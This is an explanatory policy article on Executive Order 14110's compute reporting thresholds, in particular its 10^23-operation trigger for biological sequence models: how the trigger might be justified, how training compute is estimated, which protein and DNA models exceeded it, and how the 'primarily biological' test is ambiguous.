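# The separate compute triggers for biological models and computing clusters in Executive Order 14110

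## What did the order require, and what do its three numbers measure?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects including labour, privacy and the defence of critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the federal government about the largest AI models they were training, and required owners of the largest computing clusters to report those clusters. A computing cluster is a group of machines joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task.

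Executive Order 14110 set three compute triggers for reporting. The general trigger was 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) used to train a model, where an operation is a basic calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The biological trigger was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, and applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that record the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins. The trigger for computing clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

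### The reporting duty

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president, among other things, demand information from industry for national defence. Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose one reporting duty for models and another for computing clusters.

For models, the order required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". This was the order's name for broad, very large models that could serve seriously dangerous purposes. Companies had to report any current or planned training and how they protected it, physically and against hackers, from "sophisticated threats". They also had to report who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. Weights are the numbers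 inside a model that determine its outputs, so anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

Finally, the company had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful or unexpected behaviour out of a system, and describe what it had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on four subjects: help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring and using biological weapons; the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and self-replication. The developer of an ordinary chatbot above 10^26 operations therefore had to report any biological weapons tests it had run, even though the biological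 trigger did not cover its model.

The reporting duty for clusters applied to more people and organizations but required much less information. It covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster. They had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. They did not have to report what the machines were doing or for whom.

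On its plain wording, the order required a university to report buying a big enough cluster but arguably not training a big enough model, because the duty to report models names only companies. This hardly matters for chatbots, since universities do not train them at anything like that scale, but it matters more for biological models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, surveyed nearly a hundred of these in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* and found that the leading models came from academic as well as industrial laboratories.

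Neither duty required companies to ask for permission. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that companies needed no approval before releasing a model, and that the order did not say what would happen if officials found a company's precautions inadequate. It is less obvious whether companies had to take any precautions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concluded that the order did not make companies run red-team tests or secure their weights, though they expected the reporting duty to push companies to do both, if only to avoid looking irresponsible. The interim wording on tests fits their reading. It covered the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had done no testing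 had no results to send.

Under the order, the government stood to learn more about AI development, and sooner. Before then, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), only the AI companies knew the details of their largest training runs, and officials typically learned of a new model when the public did.

### The numbers as defaults

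In section 4.2(b), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, then define "the set of technical conditions" that would bring a model or a cluster under the reporting duty, and to update those conditions regularly. The three numbers in that section were to apply "until such technical conditions are defined".

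The default covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if developers trained it "using primarily biological sequence data". Integer operations work on whole numbers. Floating-point operations, which most AI training currently uses, work on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. The order counted both kinds alike, so a developer could not have avoided the duty by switching from one to the other.

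The default for clusters applied only to machines that were in "a single datacenter", were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Section 4.2(b) set no deadline for replacing these defaults, so they could remain in force until the Secretary acted. It did not require the Secretary's eventual conditions to keep a separate number for biology, or to use computing power at all. Scharre saw the power to update the thresholds as an answer to the familiar criticism that any fixed number goes out of date in such a fast-moving field.

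### Training compute

The general and biological triggers both measure training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Developers usually estimate this total from two facts about the model, using a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

A model contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters (the weights of the reporting duty are the same thing). Its training data reaches it as tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first makes a forward pass, running the token through the model to get a prediction. It then makes a backward pass, working out how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), sets out the arithmetic in an appendix. In the forward pass each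 parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass has two sets of quantities to compute, each costing about as much as the forward pass, which adds four more. Hence the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives a worked example in its guidelines for the EU's AI law. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^22, operations. That is less than a thousandth of the order's general trigger and three quarters of its biological trigger, so the developer would have had nothing to report even if the tokens had been units of protein instead of pieces of words. With a third more protein data, 4.4 trillion tokens, the same model would have exceeded the biological trigger.

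The rule omits some computation, chiefly the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. The omission is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule against a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The study recommends finer formulas for models that train mostly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the parameters used.

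A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they actually achieved. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, as Erben and colleagues report, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. In another of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that makes about 10^23 operations, which is the level of the biological trigger. A thousand of those chips would need a little over eight days.

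Developers can make either estimate before training starts, so it was reasonable to require reports on planned training. But the order did not tell them how to count, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed. It was unclear, for example, whether to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, while EU law includes it. The choice seldom changes the total much. Fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, and it added 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Even so, a developer whose estimate was just under 10^23 could not have determined from the order whether the model exceeded the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which suggests how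 rough such estimates can be.

### A speed is not a total

The cluster trigger of 10^20 is a speed, measured in operations *per second*, whereas the other two triggers, 10^23 and 10^26, are total numbers of operations. It can't be called lower than them, just as 100 kilometres per hour can't be called less than 1,000 kilometres. Comparing them requires multiplying the speed by a length of time to get a total.

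According to Heim and Koessler, a single A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cluster at the order's trigger, also running at its peak, would do the same work in about two seconds.

No cluster runs at its peak for long. Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, assumed 30% utilisation and worked out that a cluster exactly at the trigger would need around 40 days to train a model of 10^26 operations. At 30% of 10^20, the cluster performs 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. The same cluster would reach the biological trigger's 10^23 operations in 56 minutes.

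A model could therefore be reportable when the cluster that trained it was not, and vice versa. Fist observed that a company could train a cutting-edge model on a smaller cluster by taking longer. On a cluster with a tenth of the trigger speed, 10^26 operations would take just over a year, and the company would have to report the model but not the cluster. This would have been normal for biological models, because hardware far below the cluster trigger is enough for 10^23 operations. The duty to report a cluster came from possessing it, so an owner had to report one above the trigger even if nobody ever trained a model on it and the machines only ran finished models for customers.

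### Biological sequence models

Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. They write DNA the same way, using four letters for the four kinds of nucleotide, the unit from which DNA is built. These strings are similar enough to text that developers can train models on them with much the same methods they use for language models. *PlasRAG*, a 2026 paper on an AI tool for studying small rings of bacterial DNA, describes the usual scheme, in which protein models treat each amino acid as a token and DNA models treat each nucleotide as one. The rule of six operations per parameter per token therefore still applies, with the same reservation about very long inputs. That reservation is somewhat relevant to DNA, since AlphaGenome, the model in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), takes in a million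 letters at a time.

Some of these models, such as AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Others, such as ProGen, design new protein sequences to fit a chosen function. A third group analyzes genomes. HyenaDNA identifies the stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and AlphaGenome predicts gene activity from the DNA sequence. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA that can be used for both prediction and design.

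Epoch AI points out that the boundaries between these uses are loose, because researchers often adapt models to tasks they were not built for. For example, they adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein leads to disease. Epoch AI also found that anyone could download the code and weights of the vast majority of the models it surveyed, so the developers of those models would have had little to report about how they protected the weights.

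## Why was the trigger for biological models a thousand times lower?

The government never published a derivation of 10^23, and none has become public since. The order states the biological trigger in half a sentence and gives no reason for it, and the known remarks by officials from that time concern the general trigger. The existing explanations come from think tanks, a newsletter and a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee. There is no sign that any of these commentators helped choose the number.

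The administration's worry about biology is much better documented. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that besides section 4.4, which covers the subject directly, four parts of the order refer to models that could help with biological weapons. Bill Drexel recalled in the CNAS commentary that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had told a Senate hearing three months before the signing that AI might greatly accelerate work on such weapons within two to three years.

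The number looks provisional, because Biden set a trigger for biological models before the government had commissioned the research that might have justified one. Section 4.4 told the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model pose the biggest risks. It also gave the Department of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, on how AI can increase biological risks, "including risks from generative AI models trained on biological data". The general trigger had no firmer basis. Paul Scharre of CNAS told *Time* that experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*).

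If anyone wrote down a derivation, it may be in the drafts that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with many government contracts, reportedly gave the White House. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) put online, Senator Ted Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. The letter is a hostile source, since Cruz regarded section 4 as a plan to control speech. A RAND spokesperson had described its role more modestly, as making initial recommendations for some provisions.

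### Smaller models

Biological models are much smaller than general ones. Heim and Koessler put the difference at about a hundredfold for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2. The largest biological model that Epoch AI found, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, a language model three years older. Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used ten or a hundred times as much for models with other purposes.

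A single trigger at 10^26 operations would have covered none of these biological models, since each used less than 1/150 of that compute. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of such models had been growing eight to ten times a year. Even at that rate, the largest would not have reached the general trigger for more than two years.

Size alone is a weak reason, though. Weather-forecasting models are also far below 10^26, and the order set no special trigger for them. A single trigger would have missed biological models because they are small, but someone must first have thought they were worth covering.

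Heim and Koessler even count the models' small size as a possible objection to biological triggers. When training is cheap, a low threshold applies to many developers, at some point too many for officials to oversee in practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of the field, gives an idea of how many developers there might be. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, almost as many of them from 2023 and 2024 as from the previous four years combined.

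Very few AI-enabled biological tools would have been reportable under the trigger, as John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford, pointed out while the order was still in force. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also stresses how cheap the leading tools are to develop. The drafters may have wanted a number low enough to reach the largest biological models but high enough to leave most university laboratories alone. This is a guess, but it would explain why they did not go lower.

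### More danger for less compute

Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the order set a lower threshold for biological models because systems trained on biological sequences "will learn for less computational power how to make a bioweapon". In the same testimony, available on openparliament.ca, Harris called computing power the best single indicator of what an AI system can do, but said the training data also matters.

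Taken literally, this claim overstates what a sequence model does. The model learns patterns in strings of letters and produces predictions or more strings. Someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works. It is still plausible that a model trained only on proteins should need less compute to become good at designing them than a model that must also learn unrelated subjects.

Harris gave no figure for how much less, so even the weaker version cannot explain why the factor was a thousand. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for biology at all, because researchers had published little on how biological tools improve with scale.

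*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, put more weight on what future biological models might do. It argued that chatbots mostly summarize information a determined terrorist could find through Google, whereas an AI system had already solved protein folding, a biology problem that had defeated human researchers for decades. Later systems might similarly become better than people at predicting which changes would make a virus more dangerous. On this reading, the lower trigger was a precaution against a capability that did not yet exist. The article called the general trigger "arbitrary" and did not derive the biological one either.

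### The drug-discovery example

Tim Fist of CNAS came closest to a contemporary defence of the biological trigger, in commentary published three days after the signing. Fist read the clause as an attempt to capture narrow models, built for one kind of application, and thought it made a lot of sense. In Fist's view, anyone who wanted to do serious damage with AI could soon use such a model.

Fist gave the example of a much-cited 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, who reversed the aim of an AI system for finding medicines so that it proposed toxic chemicals instead of avoiding them.

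The biological trigger would not have covered this system. It was a chemistry model, so it was not trained primarily on biological sequence data, and its training used far fewer than 10^23 operations. Lowering the compute threshold would not have changed this, because the data test would still have excluded the system. The danger came from changing the system's aim, which has little to do with how much compute was used to train it.

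The example does support the more general part of Fist's argument, which is that a scientific model can be dangerous without being able to hold a conversation or write code, so a rule written for chatbots may miss it. However, Halstead thought that most biological tools posed limited risks, and noted that nobody had published a risk assessment of them. In the same CNAS commentary as Fist, Scharre described the security risks listed in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including biological weapons, as "somewhat speculative".

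### Language models and design tools

A firmer argument for separate triggers is that large language models and biological design tools pose different risks. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, drew this distinction four months before the order in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which introduced the term "biological design tools" for systems that train on biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents.

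Language models learn from text, including scientific papers and discussion forums. They can explain a subject to a beginner, help with planning and suggest why an experiment failed. Sandbrink thinks their main risk is that they give more people access to knowledge that experts already have. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink suggested that an AI laboratory assistant might have helped the cult overcome some of its failures. But much laboratory skill is hard to write down, and Sandbrink leaves open how much of it a language model could pass on.

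Design tools mostly help people who are already skilled. Their main risk is that they increase the worst harm that the most capable people could do. Sandbrink feared that they might eventually help someone create pathogens worse than any that evolve naturally. The tools could also make biological weapons more attractive to governments by making the weapons' effects more predictable. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops.

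Language models alone let more people do what a few could do before, while design tools alone let those few do more. Sandbrink expected the two together to give more people access to the greater capabilities that design tools provide.

This difference between general models and design tools is a good reason to have two triggers. A general model helps a novice by being competent at many things, and developers achieve this by training it on enormous amounts of varied data. A design tool does not need such broad competence, because its expert user supplies the rest. We therefore cannot infer the compute at which a design tool becomes worrying from the compute at which a chatbot does. But it does not follow that the trigger for design tools must be a thousand times lower, or that compute is the right measure for them. Sandbrink's own proposals were to test models before release, consider limits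 on who may use them, and require companies that make DNA to order to screen customers' orders.

The drafters applied the distinction only partly. They gave biological models a separate trigger, but their definition of a dual-use foundation model described the biological danger as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". The interim duty to report the results of testing models for biological weapons risk likewise concerned help for non-state actors. Testing for such help suits a chatbot, but a protein design model might be useless to a novice and still extend what an expert could do. The test results would then be falsely reassuring.

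Better tests would be hard to devise. Halstead pointed out that people testing a chatbot usually check whether it can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, whereas people testing a design tool might have to produce new dangerous knowledge. Checking whether a design worked could require making it, which would be costly and very risky.

Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and noted that the design tools of 2023 could create only proteins with relatively simple, single functions. He also expected language models and design tools to overlap, since language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools.

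The biosecurity organization SecureBio nevertheless repeated the distinction in comments to NIST on the order, and CSET similarly divided AI tools for biology into chatbots and design tools. No known document shows that the drafters of section 4.2 relied on the distinction.

### Was 10^23 aimed at the next generation?

None of these arguments leads to a particular number. Officials did give a rationale for the general trigger, and we can test whether it would produce 10^23 for biology.

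A senior administration official said their understanding was that the trigger would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was primarily meant for the next generation of models, CIO Dive reported. Scharre, who attended a briefing before the order's release, similarly told Henshall that current models would fall below the trigger and the next generation of state-of-the-art models would probably exceed it. Based on leaked information, Scharre put GPT-4, then the leading public model, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general trigger.

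No official is known to have said the same of the biological trigger, so the comparison below is an inference. It uses the leading biological models of 2022, such as Meta's ESM2-15B, which Epoch AI put at 10^22 operations or more. The last row assumes that growth continued at the rates estimated at the time, which for general models ranged from a doubling every six months (Epoch AI, as Henshall reported) to one every ten months (Scharre).

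| | General models | Biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 | 10^23 |
| Leading model or models used for comparison | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | ESM2-15B and others of 2022, 10^22 or more |
| Distance to the trigger | 5 times | 10 times at most |
| Estimated growth in training compute | Doubling every 6 to 10 months | 8 to 10 times a year |
| Time to close the distance | 14 to 23 months | About 13 months at most |

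The two distances are similar. Someone who wanted a threshold just above the training compute of 2022's biological models could easily have chosen 10^23 operations.

By October 2023, that line was out of date. xTrimoPGLM-100B had finished training at the end of June, and it exceeded the biological trigger by a factor of six. Sastry and colleagues described the order's thresholds as designed to capture future developments, but reported that one existing model already appeared to exceed the biological one. A trigger of about 3 × 10^24 would have left the same fivefold margin above xTrimoPGLM-100B as above GPT-4.

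The drafters may not have known about the model, which was only a few months old. They may also have known about it but disregarded it because its developers were at Tsinghua University and a company based in China, where an American reporting duty would have been hard to enforce. Or they may have wanted to cover the largest biological models that already existed. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should set a threshold above all current models only if they believe none of them is yet dangerous enough to worry about. If the drafters knowingly set the biological trigger below the largest existing biological models, they were more cautious about biology than about chatbots. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

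The hundredfold difference in size does not produce the number either. A hundredth of 10^26 is 10^24, ten times the trigger that Biden chose.

Rounding may account for some of the gap, since all the order's compute triggers are whole powers of ten. A biological trigger of 10^24 would have covered none of the models that Epoch AI surveyed, while one of 10^22 would have covered more than a dozen, including models from academic laboratories. 10^23 was the obvious choice for a drafter who wanted a round number that excluded almost all existing biological models but that the next ones could reach.

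## Which biological models passed 10^23 operations?

At least four biological sequence models have passed the biological trigger of 10^23 operations: xTrimoPGLM-100B in 2023, ESM3 in 2024, Evo 2 in 2025 and EDEN in 2026. They used between 6 and 23 times that much compute. Evo 2 used the most, a little over 2% of the general trigger of 10^26 operations.

### xTrimoPGLM-100B

xTrimoPGLM-100B is a protein language model, which learns by filling in amino acids that its developers have hidden from it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, report that it has 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, each of them one amino acid. The usual rule gives:

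6 × 100 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 6 × 10^23 operations

That is six times the biological trigger. The training data held about 940 million different protein sequences with roughly 200 billion amino acids in total, so the model went through each sequence about five times on average to reach a trillion tokens. Repeats count in full because the trigger measured operations, not the amount of data. Even a single pass would have taken 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just above the trigger.

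The hardware gives a rough check on this figure. The developers trained the model on 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At peak speed, those chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time, so a total of 6 × 10^23 implies a utilisation of about 18%. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Chen and colleagues mention numerous hardware failures, and training collapses when they switched from the first stage to the second, which may explain the low utilisation. At an even pace, the model would have passed 10^23 operations in mid-February 2023, more than eight months before Biden signed the order. The chips' combined peak speed was about a four-hundredth of the cluster trigger.

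The developers were based mainly in China, and the Chinese AI company Zhipu provided the computing, but the Commerce Department might still have had someone in the United States to ask under the reporting requirement. The paper lists the project leader in California at BioMap Research, the biotechnology company that built the model with Tsinghua University, and one of the two lead authors did the work as an intern there. However, the training run had ended four months before the order was signed, so there was no current run to report.

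### Epoch AI's survey of January 2024

Epoch AI surveyed the field three months after the order was signed and named only one mainly biological model above the trigger, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It also named Galactica, a language model above 10^23 operations that was trained mostly on text. Over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the trigger.

Its researchers found models through published papers and surveys, leaderboards for standard tests, and past entries to CASP, a competition to predict protein structures. They also looked for frequently downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. These methods are good at finding published and popular models, but they would miss a model that a drug company had trained for its own use and never written about. A reporting duty might have revealed that kind of model.

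Estimating growth was harder, because the models varied enormously in size and no single trend fitted them well. The researchers therefore fitted trends after removing the smallest 20%, 30% and 40% of each year's models, and got growth rates between 8.7 and 10.4 times a year. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had no principled way to choose the cutoff, though the choice evidently made little difference.

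### The models since then

The table shows the four models. The compute figures for the first three come from Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the preprint that introduced Evo 2. The figure for EDEN comes from its developers, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*.

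| Model | Developers | Country | Date | Training compute | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua University, BioMap | China | June 2023 (end of training) | 6 × 10^23 | Yes, according to its developers |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | EvolutionaryScale | US | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | No, but a smaller version is open |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities | US | February 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes |
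| EDEN (28 billion parameters) | Basecamp Research, Nvidia | UK, US | Early 2026 | 1.95 × 10^24 | Unclear |

The figure for Evo 2 comes from applying the rule of six to 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. For ESM3, a protein model, Brixi and colleagues list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The rule gives 4.5 × 10^23 operations for those numbers, less than half of the 1.07 × 10^24 they report. The most likely explanation is that 771 billion counts only distinct tokens and that ESM3 trained on them more than twice. EDEN's developers report about a fifth more compute than the rule gives for 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion letters of DNA. Neither discrepancy affects whether the model passed the trigger.

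Brixi and colleagues list xTrimoPGLM as a closed model, but Chen and colleagues give a Hugging Face address for its trained weights.

There are probably other models above 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's dataset had 368 models in June 2025, but only 147 had a compute estimate, and the organization expected that some important models were missing. Even the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" are rough, since the label means it is 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of three. A model recorded at 4 × 10^22 operations might therefore have exceeded the trigger, and so might some of the dozen or so models that were just below it in January 2024.

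The smaller version of Evo 2 has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter per letter, that makes 9.4 × 10^22 operations, 6% below the trigger. But this rule undercounts for very long inputs, and the later part of the training used passages of up to a million letters, so the true total could easily be above the trigger.

Most biological models fall far below the trigger of 10^23 operations. Of the 40 DNA models compared in *GENEB* (June 2026), only ten have a billion parameters or more, and the largest two have 7 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters needs to train on about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach the trigger. Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2, had 7 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, so it reached about an eighth of the trigger.

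Protein models have less data to train on. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all known protein sequences together contained about 1.4 trillion amino acids. A model trained on all of them once would have needed about 12 billion parameters to reach the trigger. A smaller model could have reached it by repeating the data.

### Slower growth

The largest known training run for a biological model grew from 6 × 10^23 operations in June 2023 (xTrimoPGLM-100B) to 2.25 × 10^24 in February 2025 (Evo 2), or about 2.2 times a year. EDEN came out roughly a year after Evo 2 and used slightly less compute. If training compute had continued to grow eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest biological model would have reached the general trigger around the end of 2025, but no publicly known model did.

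Epoch AI has since revised its estimate. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes rapid growth in compute from 2017 to 2021, followed by a marked slowdown. The analysis separates protein language models from more specialised models such as AlphaFold, because the leading language models use about ten times as much compute, and includes only the four largest models of each kind at any given time. Among these, Epoch AI found that compute had grown by a factor of 3.7 a year for protein language models since about May 2021, and by a factor of 2.2 a year for specialised models since about May 2022.

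These estimates are uncertain. Only 18 language models and 17 specialised ones remained after filtering, and the plausible range for growth in the language models' compute is 2 to 6 times a year. When the researchers used the ten largest models instead of the four largest, the central estimate for language models fell to 2.7 times a year, with a range from 0.7 to 8.3. The bottom of that range would mean that compute was shrinking, and the top is close to the old estimate. A trend with a break fitted the data better than a steady trend, but not by enough to rule out the steady one.

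Epoch AI thought missing models were unlikely to explain the slowdown, since very large models are expensive and tend to attract attention. This argument is weaker for models that companies keep private. Still, the public record since 2023 also suggests a slowdown, so the slowdown is probably real.

If the revised estimate is right, growth had slowed more than two years before the order. The figure of 8 to 10 times a year was a six-year average that combined a fast early period with a slower recent one. At 3.7 times a year, developers starting from 10^22 operations would have taken about 21 months to reach the biological trigger, compared with 12 to 13 months at the older rate.

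One reason for the slowdown may be that more compute would not have helped much. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concluded that the availability and quality of data appeared to limit progress more than compute did. Two years earlier, Epoch AI had found that known protein sequences were nearly ten times as numerous as those in the largest training runs. The two findings are compatible because researchers have only the string of letters for most of those sequences, and know in detail what the protein does for a much smaller number.

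EDEN's developers are betting that better data will make large training runs worthwhile again. Basecamp Research, a London company, collects DNA from environments around the world, and its dataset contained more than 10 billion new genes when EDEN was trained on it. Munsamy and colleagues trained three pairs of models, using 350 billion letters of DNA for each model. One model in each pair was trained on Basecamp's data, and the other on the public environmental DNA from Evo 2's training set. As compute increased, the models trained on Basecamp's data improved faster than the others. The company stands to benefit from this result, and the largest models in the test had only 7 billion parameters.

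Biological AI tools showed no sign of a sudden jump by the spring of 2026. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a regular review by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, described their progress since March as "steady, incremental".

### The cost of reaching the trigger

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision most training uses. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second and would take about 70,000 hours to reach 10^23. A laboratory with 64 of these chips would need about 46 days. Nvidia reports that the largest Evo 2 model was trained on 2,048 of them, which at the same utilisation would have passed the trigger in about a day and a half.

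Epoch AI puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations "in the high millions of dollars". At the same rate, a run of 10^23 operations would cost in the high hundreds of thousands. Prices for chip time vary widely between providers and contracts, and each extra dollar in the hourly price of an H100 adds about $70,000 to the cost of the smaller run. Salaries and earlier experiments would add to the total.

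A run at the general trigger takes a thousand times as many chip-hours, about 70 million. On the same estimate, it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organizations can spend on a single model. A start-up with ordinary venture funding, a research institute or a well-funded university group can afford 10^23 operations.

### Who would have had to report

The general trigger applied to a handful of large AI companies, whereas the models above the biological trigger came from a much more varied group. EvolutionaryScale and Basecamp Research are start-ups, and Tsinghua is a university. The Arc Institute is a non-profit in Palo Alto that works with Stanford and two University of California campuses, according to AIwire's *Cracking Biology's Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025). Nvidia, which helped develop two of the four models, is the only very large company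 among the developers in the table.

Even so, the trigger would probably not have burdened academic biology as a whole. Epoch AI collected 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 and found that universities had built the vast majority of those whose developers it could identify. Most of the models had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, far too few to reach 10^23 operations on the amounts of data that academic groups normally use. Companies were much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considered notable.

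For the few models above 10^23 operations, it mattered more that only companies had to report models. Every model in the table had at least one company among its developers, so this would not necessarily have exempted any of them. The Arc Institute could have argued that it was not a company, but Nvidia, whose scientists helped build Evo 2, could hardly have done so. If a non-profit or university had rented the same chips and built the model alone, there might have been no one required to report it.

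International collaboration would also have complicated reporting. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI had developer information, 249 involved organizations from more than one country. The order did not specify which partner should report a joint model, or whether an American partner with a minor role had to report one that a foreign laboratory had trained.

Even fewer models were reportable because the order was in force so briefly. ESM3 is the clearest example of a reportable model among the four, since an American company released it in June 2024, while the order was in force. xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training before the order was issued, and EDEN came out a year after Trump revoked the order.

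Evo 2 is a borderline case. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* dates the preprint to 19 February 2025, 30 days after the revocation. Training alone would have taken about 32 days on 2,048 chips at 40% utilisation, and the researchers then had to test the model and write up the results. So they almost certainly started training while the duty still applied. The duty also covered planned training.

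The trigger could have covered many more developers if officials had counted the operations used to train an original model toward the total for its fine-tuned versions. About one in five of the models that Epoch AI collected were adaptations of an existing model, most often one from Meta's ESM-2 family. The largest ESM-2 model has 15 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, which took about nine tenths of the operations needed to reach the trigger. Adapting a model usually takes little compute, but with the original's operations included, any company that adapted Evo 2 to its own data would have had a model above 10^23 operations.

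## Which models count as trained on "primarily biological sequence data"?

A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences clearly counts, while a language model trained mostly on English text almost certainly does not, even if its training data also included many sequences. The order did not explain how to measure "primarily", so developers of models in between could not tell whether theirs counted. A further problem is that the reporting duty applied to dual-use foundation models, and the order's definition of that term seems to exclude most biological models.

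Section 3 of the order, which lists its definitions, does not define "primarily" or "biological sequence data". The Federal Register version of the section has 33 entries, including "integer operation", "omics" and "testbed".

### Measuring "primarily"

In ordinary English, "primarily" usually suggests more than half, and Epoch AI read it that way, but it could also mean the largest of several parts. If a model's data were 40% biological sequences, 30% text and 30% images, sequences would be the largest part without being a majority.

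It is also unclear how to measure the share of biological data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 1 billion proteins, averaging 200 amino acids each, and 100 million scientific documents, averaging 1,500 tokens each. Each amino acid is one token and takes up one byte, while each text token takes up four bytes. Training uses each protein once and each document twice, for a total of 500 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, slightly above the biological trigger.

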